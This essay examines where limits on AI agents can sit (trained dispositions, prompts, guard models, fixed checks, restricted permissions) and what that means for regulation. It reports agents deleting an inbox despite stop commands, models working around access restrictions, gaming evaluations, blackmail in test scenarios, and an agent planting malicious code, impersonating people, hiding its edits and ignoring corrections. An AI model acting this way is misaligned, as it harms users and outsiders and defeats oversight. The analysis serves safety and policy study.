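# Enforcing AI behaviour through architecture rather than instruction, and what that implies for regulation

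## Where a limit on an AI system can be placed

People who build or use an artificial intelligence (AI) system have two broad ways of keeping it within limits. They can train and instruct it not to do certain things and rely on it to comply, or they can build its surroundings so that a forbidden action has no effect even if the system attempts it. Legal scholars have studied built-in barriers since the 1990s under the name "code as regulation", mostly with human users in mind. AI systems now send messages, move money and change records as well as produce text, so lawmakers face the same choice between requiring good behaviour from the system itself and requiring a barrier around it.

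### Models, training and tool calls

Most of these systems are built on a language model, a program that takes in text, calculates which fragment is likely to come next, and writes an answer one fragment at a time. The calculation runs through a network of simple processing units, and numbers called weights set the strength of the connections between them.

Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, called weights, so that it tends to behave in a certain way without anyone telling it to. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts, developers first expose the model to billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes mistakes. In a later stage, post-training, developers feed it smaller sets of chosen examples, or reward the outputs that people prefer and penalise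 the rest. If a model is trained to be careful with other people's property, that tendency is spread across its weights, and there is no line of code for it that an inspector could find and read.

The company offering a product can also set limits in a system prompt, which is text placed ahead of whatever the user types. It usually sets out the model's role and the things it must not do. The model receives the system prompt, the user's messages and any documents the task requires as one long text, and continues from there. It follows the instructions because training has made it likely to. Instructions can conflict, so developers also train models to follow an order of priority. For example, OpenAI's published specification of how its models should behave centres on a "Chain of Command" for deciding which instructions apply.

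A model by itself only produces text. An agent is a model connected to tools, meaning other software that can search the web, edit a file or send an email. The model uses these tools through tool calls, which Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for programmers, describes step by step. The surrounding software sends the model the user's request with a list of available tools and the inputs each one accepts. The model replies with a structured request, such as the name of a tool and the number of an email. The software runs the operation and returns the result, and this repeats until the model gives a final answer. According to the guide, "The model never runs anything on its own," so other software always controls what happens between the request and the operation.

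### An assistant that must never delete an email

Suppose a company offers an assistant that summarises a person's email each morning. The assistant needs to read the mailbox but must never delete a message. The company has to decide where to place that limit.

In a similar real case from February 2026, an agent called OpenClaw began deleting emails from the inbox of Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and had added, "don't action until I tell you to". This arrangement had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was far larger, and its contents triggered compaction, a step in which the software condenses earlier text to make room for more. By Yue's account, her instruction was lost during compaction, before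 the agent began deleting.

It is unclear how much email Yue lost. Fortune (2026) reported that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only that it tried to delete emails and continued despite repeated commands to stop. Yue had to run to the computer hosting the agent and end the program. The cause is also uncertain, since the account of it is Yue's own reconstruction. Another user suspected that standing instructions to "be proactive" were to blame, and Yue replied that she had removed all she could find but might have missed some. On either explanation, the mailbox's only safeguard against the agent's decisions was text instructions.

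### Five positions for the limit

The company has at least five places to put its ban on deletion.

| Where the limit sits | Who sets it | Does it need the model's cooperation? | If the model wrongly tries to delete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained disposition | The model's developer | Yes | Nothing stops the deletion |
| Written instruction | The company offering the assistant, or the user | Yes | Nothing stops the deletion |
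| Guard model | The supplier of the agent software, often with settings for the customer | No | The email survives if the guard model recognises the mistake |
| Fixed check on each tool call | The supplier of the agent software, the company or the user | No | The software refuses the call, provided the check covers it |
| Interface with no delete function | The email service, and the company that chooses which access to request | No | The request has nothing to act on |

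A trained disposition stays with the model wherever it is deployed, and it can cover situations that nobody thought to write down. But it can't be tailored to each use. A general-purpose model is trained for thousands of uses, some of which require deleting things, so the developer cannot sensibly train it never to delete. The developer can only make the model inclined to be careful or to ask first.

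A written instruction is more exact and easy to add, since the company only has to put "never delete an email" in the system prompt. But the instruction works only while it remains in the text the model receives, and only if the model gives it more weight than everything else there, including emails from strangers that may contain their own instructions. *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (2026), by the Microsoft engineers Sanchit Mehta and Vishesh Agarwal, says that a prompt can tell an agent what to do but cannot guarantee that the agent will do it.

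A guard model is a second AI model that judges the first one's proposed actions before they take effect. Anthropic built one into Claude Code, its agent for programmers. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the guard model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but none of the agent's own commentary, so the agent's justifications cannot influence its decision. In a test on 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped what the user wanted, it let 17% through, though this figure is rough because the sample is small. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the guard model had correctly identified the danger but treated something the user had said as permission for more than it covered. In a mailbox, the equivalent would be treating a user's request to "tidy this up" as consent to delete messages.

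In a fixed check, ordinary software compares each tool call with a list and refuses any call on it, without interpretation of that kind. Security engineers call a component that checks every relevant action against a policy a "reference monitor". Claude Code also has fixed checks, which run before the guard model does. Anthropic notes in its documentation that the software, not the model, enforces these permission rules, so an instruction affects what the model attempts but not what the software allows. A user can ban only certain uses of a tool, in which case the tool stays available and the software blocks the matching calls. If the user bans a tool outright, the software removes it from the text the model receives, so the model has no sign that the tool exists.

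An outright ban on deletion is already close to the fifth position, an interface that offers no way to delete. Email services make this practical by offering separate levels of access. Google lets an outside application request permission only to view a Gmail user's messages and settings. A broader permission adds composing and sending but still rules out immediate, permanent deletion, which requires the broadest permission. An assistant that summarises email needs only the viewing permission. Under the principle of least privilege, a system should have no more access than its task requires. If the assistant has only viewing rights, the mailbox stays unchanged even if the model outputs a request to delete.

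### Outside the model does not mean infallible

These positions differ first in whether the limit sits inside the model or outside it. Training and instructions work inside the model by shaping what it tends to do, and they provide no backup if that tendency fails. Architectural enforcement places the limit outside the model, in the software and permissions around it. The guard model, the fixed check and the reduced interface all do this, so they work whether or not the model behaves as intended.

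The other question is whether the limit is a fixed check or a fallible judgement. Even a limit outside the model can be fallible. The guard model, for example, is itself a language model that weighs context and sometimes gets it wrong. Only the fixed check and the missing function are hard constraints, meaning limits that block an action outright and that the model cannot waive.

A person who approves each action is also outside the model, and may be even more fallible than a guard model. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced one routine request for approval with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the guard model blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about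 5% after fifty or more requests. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers may have been careless because they had no projects of their own at stake, but the gap is still large. Anthropic says that its guard model does not eliminate risk, and recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

Fixed checks give the same answer to the same call every time, but they can fail if whoever writes them overlooks another route to the same action. According to a University of Vermont guide to Claude Code, the agent can reach a user's files through its built-in file tools or through a command line from which it can start other programs. A control on one does not automatically cover the other. The email assistant could have the same weakness. If it can also operate a web browser in which the user is logged in to the mail service, blocking the delete tool achieves little, because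 the assistant can click the delete button in the browser.

### Rules, standards and the people a regulator can address

Where a limit should be placed depends partly on whether it is worded as what lawyers call a rule or a standard. A rule, such as a 50 km/h speed limit, fixes the forbidden conduct in advance, while a standard, such as a duty to drive with reasonable care, leaves it to judgement. A speed camera can apply the speed limit, but deciding whether someone drove with reasonable care means looking at the weather, the road and the traffic, usually after the event.

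Software can apply a rule such as "never delete an email", because deletion is a distinct operation with a name. No list of forbidden operations captures a standard such as "never delete an email the owner would want to keep", so applying it takes judgement from a trained model, a guard model or a person. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority gives deployers similar advice in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). It prefers fixed limits at the level of the system to limits written into prompts, especially for higher-risk actions, but accepts that model-based safeguards can work best where a risk is hard to define in advance, as with harmful content. Even the simple rule requires someone to decide whether moving a message to the trash counts as deletion. Google's middle level of access, for example, allows that but prevents permanent deletion.

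A regulator has to act through the people and companies around a model, each of which controls different positions where a limit can be placed. The model developer controls training. The deployer, meaning the organisation that puts the assistant into use, writes the system prompt and chooses which access to request. The tool provider, here the email service, decides which kinds of access exist. The user grants the access and types the requests. IMDA adds the firms that supply agent platforms and finished applications, and notes that one organisation often fills several of these roles. Some model developers also run certain tools, such as web search, on their own servers, so they also control what happens between the request and the operation for those tools.

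European Union law already divides duties in roughly this way, though it has no separate category for agents. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that the EU's AI Act does not define the word "agent". When an agent is built on another company's general-purpose model, the Act covers the model and the agent separately. The model's provider has one set of duties. The agent is an AI system, and if its use counts as high-risk, as screening job applicants does, the system's provider and its deployer each have their own duties.

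Who a duty falls on therefore limits what it can achieve. If a regulator orders a company that only develops models to ensure that no assistant ever deletes email without permission, the company can do little beyond training its models, because it does not control access to anyone's mailbox. An order requiring the email service to offer view-only access would make the strongest limit available to every assistant on the market, but would not require any of them to use it. A second duty would have to require the deployer to request no more access than the task needs.

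## Software as a form of regulation

An email service that offers view-only access sets a rule for every assistant that connects to it, although no legislature has passed one. Legal scholars took up such rules in the 1990s, while working out how law applied to the internet. In *Lex Informatica*, Reidenberg (1998) argued that governments are not the only rule-makers on computer networks, because the technology's capabilities and its designers' choices also impose rules on users. These rules can come from the network's technical standards, the configuration of a particular system, or users' own settings, which act as local default rules. In the email example, the service's menu of access levels is a design choice, and a user who grants only viewing rights sets a local default. Reidenberg called the whole set of rules "Lex Informatica" and wanted policymakers to understand and encourage it.

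### What "code is law" claims

The idea became famous through *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace*, a 1999 book by the law professor Lawrence Lessig. Katyal (2022) describes Reidenberg's theory as the book's backbone. Lessig named four things that constrain what people do: law, social norms, markets and architecture, meaning the physical world, especially the parts people build. His contribution was to add architecture to the other three, which lawyers already had ways of thinking about. In *Cyberspace's Constitution*, for example, Lessig (2000) credited the Chicago School of economics with teaching lawyers how markets regulate.

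Lessig illustrated the differences with the example of a neighbour's air-conditioned house, empty for the weekend. The law of trespass and the norms of neighbourliness both discourage a break-in, but their penalties come afterwards. The lock on the door works at the moment of entry. The market also acts in advance, because people have to pay for an air conditioner before they can own one. Cohen (2023) calls Lessig's scheme a "simple, flat taxonomy", and it certainly simplifies, since markets, for instance, depend on laws and norms that stop people from taking things without paying.

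In Lessig's account, software constrains people online as walls and locks do in physical space. Its effects also reach users offline. If a shopping site has no button for returns, for example, a customer is left with a pair of shoes they don't want.

"Code is law" is shorthand for this observation. It describes code's effect on conduct, not its legal authority. A program can block a lawful act, or have a flaw that lets someone read a stranger's email, without changing whether either act is lawful. Grimmelmann (2005), in *Regulation by Software*, considers the slogan a misleading way of saying that code is architecture. *Code Is Law, Or Is It?*, a blog post from the same year, treats it as a reminder to lawyers that a technical solution may work as well as a legal one.

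Lessig (2000), in *Lawrence Lessig on the increasing regulation of cyberspace*, warned that people who think of liberty as freedom from government fail to see the regulator built into the network. *The Code Is the Law*, a 1999 article, gives an example. Hardly anyone noticed in 1995 when the Netscape browser introduced cookies, which made it easier to track people across the web. When Intel announced a processor with a built-in identification number a few years later, people were outraged, and the article counts that reaction as progress.

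Lessig also argued that governments and businesses can influence how programmers write software, so if software shapes conduct, they can use it to steer people. This is the part of his argument that matters most to a regulator. Grimmelmann thought scholars had debated it so much that they had barely examined the assumption behind it, that software regulates in the same way as physical architecture.

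### Three traits of software

Grimmelmann concluded that the resemblance is only partial. Like architecture, software is automated. Once the programmer has finished, it makes decisions mechanically, just as a locked door keeps a thief out when no guard is watching, whereas a court needs judges and lawyers for every case. Software is also immediate, meaning that it stops the forbidden act instead of punishing it later. It therefore has to decide at that moment, using only the facts its programmer thought relevant, and cannot consider facts that emerge later.

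But software is also plastic, and in this respect it is closer to law. A programmer can build almost any system she can describe precisely, while physical structures allow only crude rules. A speed bump, for example, slows ambulances as well as joyriders. Grimmelmann imagined a virtual drinks machine that refuses to serve anyone who has ever shaken another machine, a rule too selective for a physical barrier to enforce. Because of this combination of traits, he treated software as a separate form of regulation, alongside Lessig's four.

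A fixed check on the email assistant has all three traits. It works even when nobody at the company is awake, and it stops a deletion before any message disappears. The company could also refine it, for example to let the assistant delete newsletters more than a year old from senders the user has never answered.

### Four consequences, tested on the mailbox

From these traits Grimmelmann derived four patterns that he expected wherever software regulates. One is that software applies rules rather than standards. The programmer has settled the response to every input in advance, so nobody can plead special circumstances when the rule is applied. People who apply legal rules always have some leeway because they must decide whether the facts fit the rule. Grimmelmann pointed out that ordinary software has no such step, and that its rules can become enormously complicated without becoming ambiguous.

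A ban on permanent deletion suits this pattern well. But if a user with a full mailbox asks the assistant to clear out ten thousand advertisements, the check blocks the deletion, just as it would block one the user never wanted. Its code doesn't take the user's wishes into account.

Software can also regulate without being transparent. A user sees that a program allowed one thing and refused another, but may never learn what the rule is or that someone chose it deliberately. Grimmelmann cites media players with no button for saving a stream, which is usually a deliberate choice for copyright owners. When several programs work together, it can be hard to tell who is responsible for a refusal. If the assistant fails to delete a message, the cause could be the email service's permissions, a setting in the agent platform, the company's own check or a broken connection. The assistant may be unable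 to explain the failure, since the model gets no indication that the software has removed a tool.

Regulation through software risks being opaque, but it isn't always. For example, a consent screen where the user chooses between "view" and "delete" is easier to understand than most legislation.

The third pattern is that people cannot ignore software rules, whereas they often ignore legal ones with good results. Whaling crews had their own customs for who owned a harpooned whale, varying by species and hunting method, and courts stayed out unless somebody brought a complaint. Software applies its rule even when everyone involved would prefer another, and they can only try to undo the result. Grimmelmann mentions music tracks that stopped playing when their buyers moved to another country, although copyright law does not prohibit taking a music collection abroad. The programmer may never hear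 about such cases. In the mailbox example, how much this matters depends on who controls the setting. A user who can widen the assistant's permissions in a minute loses little, while an employee who has to ask the IT department may give up.

The last pattern is sudden failure, which can happen because a rule that nobody can ignore may still be possible to get around. Almost every program contains mistakes, and typing one equals sign where two belong has opened security holes in operating systems. Attackers can use software to search for such mistakes, and each failed attempt takes only a few milliseconds. Testing a legal loophole can take years, and a judge may close it anyway, whereas software has no judge to notice that a result is absurd. If an update to the agent platform renames the delete operation, a check that looks for the old name will let every deletion through without warning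 anyone. View-only access is sturdier because it does not depend on recognising particular calls, but it still relies on the email service's code being correct.

These patterns help with some tasks and hurt with others, so Grimmelmann proposed checking each one before choosing software as the regulator. He concluded that software works well for online markets such as eBay, because the rules are simple, buyers and sellers gain little by evading them, and a crash doesn't harm the goods. He thought it was a poor fit for digital rights management, which uses software to stop people from copying music and films. Copyright law allows "fair use", a standard that fixed rules capture poorly. Many users also want to defeat the system, and they need to find only one hole. A Norwegian teenager broke the protection on DVDs with a short program. The US Congress had made it illegal to distribute such programs,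 which Grimmelmann took as an admission that the software could not be trusted to work alone.

A mailbox owner is more like an eBay bidder than someone copying films, because they would gain nothing by getting around the limit. The assistant is harder to classify. It isn't trying to own the emails, but it may still try one way around the limit after another to finish a task, or because it has picked up instructions from a stranger's message.

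### When the constrained actor is a machine

Lessig was describing constraints on people, and most of the four have little direct effect on a machine. An AI agent has no money of its own, so neither a price nor a fine affects it directly. Developers use negative scores in training, but Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, warn against mistaking these for pain or punishment. Norms work somewhat better, because training can give a model habits that resemble them, and some scholars propose training AI systems to follow the law itself. Architecture is the only constraint that works on a model in the same way as on a person, since neither can use a delete function that is missing.

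Law therefore still has to address a firm or a person. Desai and Riedl recount that in 2022 an Air Canada chatbot wrongly told a customer that a discount was available. The airline refused to honour it and suggested to a tribunal in British Columbia that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected the argument. Desai and Riedl worry that treating software as a legal person would let companies escape liability.

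The result is a longer chain than the one Lessig described. The law binds a firm, the firm builds a limit into its software, the limit constrains the model, and the user has to accept the outcome. The legal theorists Roger Brownsword and Mireille Hildebrandt have asked whether built-in limits leave people enough freedom to make moral choices or contest a rule. In this chain, that concern applies to the user, but it is much less clear that anything is lost when a model has no opportunity to misbehave.

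### Software that interprets standards

Language models also undermine the claim that software can only apply rules. Grimmelmann thought software could not make case-by-case judgements, but he was writing in 2005, when computers had great difficulty understanding ordinary language. A language model can now make judgements of this kind. Given the instruction "delete nothing the owner would want to keep", it can read a message from the owner's landlord and conclude that the message should be kept.

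His definition can be stretched to cover this. He discussed Deep Blue, the chess computer, whose program fixed its response to every position although nobody could have stated the rule it followed. A language model is similar, except that many products add some randomness when choosing each fragment of text. But stretching the definition this far gives up most of what makes rules useful. Nobody can read the model's "rule" in advance, and a small change of wording may alter the result. It also brings back the step of deciding what the facts amount to, which is where Anthropic's guard model went wrong in most of the misses that Anthropic examined.

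A guard model is thus automated and immediate like other software, but it exercises discretion as a judge does. Law & Liberty's *Rules, Standards, and the Era of Computation* offers a reason to welcome such systems. The main drawback of standards is that people cannot be sure how a court will apply them, and this drawback shrinks as computers get better at finding and predicting the law. But that argument concerns people trying to learn what the law requires of them, and it does not show that a model's own verdict is reliable enough to be the only safeguard against an agent taking an irreversible action.

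Grimmelmann's analysis therefore fits some of the software around a model much better than the model itself. It applies almost unchanged to fixed checks and access permissions. His points about opacity and sudden failure also hold for trained dispositions, written instructions and guard models, but these lack the rule-bound precision he describes.

### Can software discipline agents better than law disciplines people?

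Agency law governs people who act on behalf of others, such as an employee who buys supplies for a company. It calls the person who acts the "agent" and the person they act for the "principal". A human agent must stay within the authority the principal gave them and put the principal's interests first. An agent who breaches these duties may lose pay, or have to return money or pay damages. The law relies on agents fearing these consequences, but some misbehave anyway.

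Desai and Riedl, a law professor and a computer scientist, argue that ordinary software architecture can control AI agents, arguably more strongly than legal rules control human agents. They use agency law as a list of harms to avoid and ask how existing engineering addresses each one. Their main answer is the application programming interface (API), which specifies what one program must send to another and what it will get back. An AI agent can affect the outside world only by calling such interfaces, and the receiving program can reject the call.

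In their example, a historian named Marla asks an agent to acquire any references to an obscure theory in biology and forgets to set a maximum price. The agent finds a rare book priced at $24 million because two sellers' pricing programs have been reacting to each other. (Something similar happened on Amazon in 2011, with a book about flies.) The agent places the order using Marla's stored card details. The card company's software declines the payment because the price exceeds her credit limit, and the agent reports that it could not buy the book. With a human agent, Marla might have faced a dispute over whether her vague request had authorised the purchase.

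The example shows that a credit limit can stop a purchase even when the user's instruction was careless, because another company enforces the limit and the agent cannot override it. But the limit protects the lender and reflects very little of what Marla wanted. If the book had cost $4,000 and her limit was $5,000, the payment would have gone through. Desai and Riedl cite a real case in which a *Washington Post* reporter's agent, OpenAI's Operator, spent $31.43 on a dozen eggs, including delivery. Operator was supposed to ask before taking any significant action, but did not. Nothing about the order would have triggered a refusal by any interface. The card company notified the reporter, who could have disputed the charge, but only after the purchase.

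Online shopping is also an unusually favourable setting. Sellers, banks and platforms lose money when mistaken orders go through, so they have spent decades building checks. Few outsiders have a comparable reason to protect a private mailbox. Desai and Riedl mention the OpenClaw incident and accept that each additional interface an agent can use raises the risk of a mistake. An interface can confirm that a program has permission to delete messages, but it cannot check whether the owner wants a particular message deleted. Architecture would have prevented the deletions only if someone had withheld that permission.

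The argument is weaker still when an agent has wide access to a computer. Desai and Riedl acknowledge that OpenClaw can do anything on the command line that its user could, so it can get around barriers that depend on the agent not knowing about other interfaces. They reply that outside services would still require a login, and that training makes most commercial models unlikely to attempt serious harm. But logins are less effective against a user's own assistant than against strangers, because the assistant may be running on a machine where the user is already logged in.

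Website owners have a related problem because an agent operating a browser can pass for a human shopper. In March 2026 Amazon won a preliminary injunction against the AI company Perplexity, whose browser had shopped on Amazon's site for users and concealed that an agent was operating it. Desai and Riedl cite the case to show that businesses want to know when they are dealing with an agent. Amazon also turned to a court to keep agents out, much as copyright owners turned to Congress.

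Interfaces cannot enforce every duty. Suppose Marla asks for a record player costing less than $450, and the agent buys one for $350 although another shop sells the same model for $300. The agent's maker has a commission deal with the more expensive shop. Every interface has worked correctly and the price is within her limit, but a human agent who did this would have breached the duty of loyalty. Desai and Riedl recognise this gap and propose training models to be loyal and to disclose that they are acting for someone, so for this duty they rely on the model's own disposition. Their claim that architecture is stronger than agency law holds for limits on spending, identity and access, if someone has set those limits correctly, but not for loyalty or for interpreting a vague request sensibly.

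### Preventing a violation or punishing it

Researchers who study groups of interacting software agents have two terms for the choice in these examples. Ghoroghi (2026) explains in *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* that "regimentation" means building a system so that violations are impossible, while "enforcement" means detecting violations and imposing sanctions. Architectural enforcement through a hard constraint is regimentation in this vocabulary, so the terms "prevention" and "detection and sanction" are less confusing.

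Sanctions work only on those who value what the sanctioning body can take away. A check placed between a decision and its execution works whatever the actor values, because it stops a forbidden command from running. This favours prevention where the actor is an AI system. Detection remains useful, but the sanctioning body then has to penalise a firm or person, or withdraw the system's access.

Ghoroghi, writing about buildings run by AI agents, points out that software can block a command but cannot guarantee a physical state. Suppose a rule requires every flat to stay above 18°C. A checking program can refuse an instruction to turn the heating off, but the flat may still get too cold because the weather is worse than forecast or a sensor is faulty. Ghoroghi therefore wants every refusal to leave the building under a safe fallback setting, and monitoring to continue after a command is approved.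 Checking commands one at a time is also not enough, because several commands that each let a building cool slightly may be harmless alone but together use up the stored warmth. The paper is a research agenda and reports no trial of the design, though it draws on established methods for controlling machinery safely.

The same distinction applies to the mailbox. "The assistant must not permanently delete a message" concerns an action, which view-only access prevents. "The owner must not lose any mail" concerns a state of affairs, which only monitoring and backups can protect, because another application with broader permissions could cause a loss at any time. A check can use only the facts available when the call arrives, while a person reviewing a log the next day can find out what the owner wanted and whether any harm resulted. A later review may be enough if the assistant has moved a message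 to the trash, because the owner can still restore it. After a permanent deletion, the review can establish who was at fault but cannot recover the message.

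## Training and instructing AI systems to follow rules

View-only access can stop an assistant from deleting an email, but no permission setting can ensure that the emails it writes are honest. An assistant could defraud or defame someone using only the tools it is allowed to use, because whether a message is fraudulent or defamatory depends on what it says and who receives it. Preventing such misuse takes judgement, and the most direct way to supply it is to train and instruct the acting model.

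### The case for law-following AI

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue for this method in *Law-Following AI*. They focus on future agents that can do any computer task as well as a human expert. In their view, such an agent should be loyal to its principal but refuse to break the law for them.

The idea of rule-following machines goes back at least to Isaac Asimov's robot stories. Many of the legal scholars who took it up imagined programmers translating a small, fixed set of laws into code before releasing a system. O'Keefe and colleagues cite several examples. Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey wrote in 2019 that if a court ordered a robot to ignore race, someone would have to translate the order into code the robot could process. Ashley Deeks expected the programmers of autonomous weapons to have to encode every applicable rule of the law of armed conflict. If this view were right,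 a machine could follow only the parts of the law that could be written as formal rules, which would exclude most standards.

O'Keefe and colleagues think AI progress has undermined this assumption. Their argument has five premises:

1. Many things people do on a computer are crimes or civil wrongs, so an agent that can do the same work can cause the same harm.
2. A loyal agent is not necessarily a lawful one. O'Keefe and colleagues use the term "AI henchman" for an agent that breaks the law whenever this serves its principal, and they expect that there may be a market for such agents.
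3. Making people liable for what their agents do helps but leaves gaps, especially in government, where immunity rules often protect officials and the state from lawsuits.
4. Current models can already read laws in ordinary language and reason about them with some reliability. They can also search for statutes and court decisions, so nobody has to translate the law into code.
5. People design AI agents, so they can design them to refuse illegal acts.

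They conclude that the law should require agents in high-stakes settings to have, as a basic drive, "a strong motivation to obey the law", a phrase from an earlier book by Samir Chopra and Laurence White.

O'Keefe and colleagues prioritise obedience to the core of criminal law, constitutional law and basic tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as negligence. They don't ask agents to obey every law perfectly, and they accept that an agent might sometimes be allowed to take an action that could turn out to be illegal. They consider the case for their proposal strongest where agents replace government officials, because a government staffed by agents that follow any order would have nobody to refuse an unlawful one.

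They also argue that law is a better target for training than a company's own idea of good values, because democratically enacted laws have a legitimacy that a developer's preferences lack. This matters to anyone uneasy about a few firms deciding what a widely used assistant will do.

O'Keefe and colleagues draw on Lessig's point that designers can build regulatory aims into digital products. But they mostly have in mind designing the agent's own dispositions, so the limit on its behaviour would be inside the model, with no backup if that limit failed.

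In late 2026, there is little doubt that models can read a statute and apply it to a set of facts. But many people understand the law and still break it, so the argument also depends on developers being able to make models reliably obey the laws they understand.

### Obeying the law or passing the test

Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, doubts that developers can make AI agents follow the law. The critique accepts the legal half of O'Keefe and colleagues' proposal, under which agents would have legal duties but no rights. Spanish law, for example, already allows fines and lawsuits against investment funds and communities of property owners, although neither is a legal person. On the technical half, O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that agents will not follow the law by default and that current methods cannot reliably make them do so, but Hernandez Delgado objects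 that they give no technical reason why law should be easier to instil than any other set of values.

The central worry is what Hernandez Delgado calls "performative compliance", in which a model avoids illegal acts only when somebody seems to be checking. Developers can only reward the behaviour they observe, so such a model will score as well in training and in tests as one that avoids illegal acts in general. The two differ only once the checking stops, which is when compliance matters most. Hernandez Delgado cites a 2024 study by Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues as evidence that capable models can recognise an evaluation and adjust behaviour to pass it. A legal duty to build law-following agents might then reward, in the critique's words, "the simulation, rather than the substance, of lawful behaviour".

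Hernandez Delgado also asks whether an agent should follow the letter of the law or its spirit. If a law requires sellers to disclose a booking fee, an agent trained to follow the letter might disclose it in pale grey text at the bottom of the page. To follow the spirit, an agent would have to work out what the law is for, which Hernandez Delgado argues takes moral and social reasoning. Training agents to do this would bring back the disputes about values that relying on law was supposed to avoid.

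Law offers a partial answer to the problem of interpretation. Courts have long interpreted statutes by their purpose and published their reasons, so a model has many worked examples to learn from, and courts can settle disagreements about the result. Nothing comparable exists for "human values" in general. Many serious cases also need no subtle interpretation. For example, an agent can see that it shouldn't blackmail anyone without theorising about the purpose of the law.

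That example comes from experiments Hernandez Delgado relies on, in which Anthropic researchers put models into invented workplace scenarios and some of them resorted to blackmail. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress in reducing such behaviour in the original tests. The same researchers also describe agents altering records and hiding a change to some code, so the wider problem remains. A critic worried about performative compliance would also expect better scores on a well-known test, whether or not the underlying disposition had improved.

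### Why an instruction is not a guarantee

A company that doesn't fully trust a model's training can add written instructions, and these usually help. But a language model has no separate part that enforces an instruction, so "never delete an email" is only one influence on what it does. Training to be careful reinforces the instruction, but training to finish tasks, an impatient request from the user, or a line in a document the model has just opened may work against it.

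Long sessions make this worse because the software condenses earlier text and can lose an instruction, as Summer Yue believed happened to hers. The summary can also introduce mistakes. In a case the UK AI Security Institute investigated in 2026, an automatic summary referred to real people with words such as "persona" and "sim", and the agent then continued its work from that summary.

Instructions also cover only what somebody thought to write down. People leave much unsaid when they delegate a task, and they expect an assistant to notice obvious restrictions. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of cases in which its Claude models did not respect such restrictions. Claude ran commands on a server whose software had a basic flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, obtained data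 that was behind a fee or an access token, and got around limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic said the cases it had found so far had minimal real-world impact, and considered them much less serious than the incidents it had disclosed earlier in 2026, when models in its cybersecurity tests broke into outside systems.

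The detailed examples in Anthropic's report came from ordinary tasks such as web searches, scientific analysis and filling in forms, according to *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들* (2026), a summary of the report on a Korean developers' forum. In most of them, the model could not finish the task as given and worked around the restriction instead of stopping, which Anthropic calls "persistence". Anthropic thought some of the failures might not have happened if the tasks had stated clearly which systems and actions were allowed. It added that people give agents vague tasks every day, so it also relies on other layers of defence. It switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it had checked their security and monitoring.

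Better instructions would therefore have helped, but only as far as their writers foresaw the problem. Anyone can already see from a fee or an access token that access is conditional. If a model treats that condition as an obstacle to finishing the job, its training has a weakness that a longer list of prohibitions will only partly compensate for.

### A hacking exercise that reached real people

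The most detailed evidence on the dispositions models acquire in training comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests what advanced models can do. In July 2026 it gave seven models an exercise in which an agent had to break into a simulated network, for example to find a protected piece of data. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs, in ten of which agents acted against real people and organisations unconnected to the exercise.

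AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs, about one in five, went wrong.

In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also left instructions where it expected other AI systems to read and follow them. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. But AISI said that in several cases harm had been only narrowly avoided, and that this had depended on people being vigilant rather than on any technical barrier.

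These runs do not show how the models behave in ordinary use. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that developers normally use to block hacking. It had also set up the task incorrectly in some runs, which led the agent to conclude that it could succeed only by going beyond the permitted scope. This error explains only part of the behaviour, because an agent also went beyond the scope in some runs where it had the instructions it needed.

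AISI had not specifically told the agents to leave outsiders alone or to avoid deceiving people. It said it had not been clear that models with alignment training, which is meant to make a model act as its developers and users intend, needed such instructions. The incident was thus mainly a failure of disposition. It is also close to the situation O'Keefe and colleagues have in mind, because planting malicious code in a stranger's software would probably be a crime if a person did it. An agent that reliably obeyed the law would not have needed a specific instruction against doing so.

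### What happened when researchers corrected the facts

Mythos 5 may simply have mistaken the people it was targeting for characters in the exercise. In its reasoning, the text a model writes before it acts, it had called them "personas". Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. If the model had attacked only because it was misinformed, giving it the correct facts should have stopped it.

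The researchers went back to the moment before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and had the software condense the session into a summary. They replaced the misleading words with neutral ones and inserted up to 16 clarifications, such as that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise. The model continued from the edited summary for up to 50 turns. A simulator without internet access generated the results of its tool calls, so none of its actions reached anyone. The researchers also asked the model directly whether an attack was within the scope of the exercise and whether it would harm a real person.

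They ran 25 trials at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to 16, which made 225 trials per model. Once the summary contained about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. Its attack rate stayed the same. Even with all 16 clarifications in place, it went on with the attack in every trial. (The researchers counted preparing an attack as well as carrying one out.)

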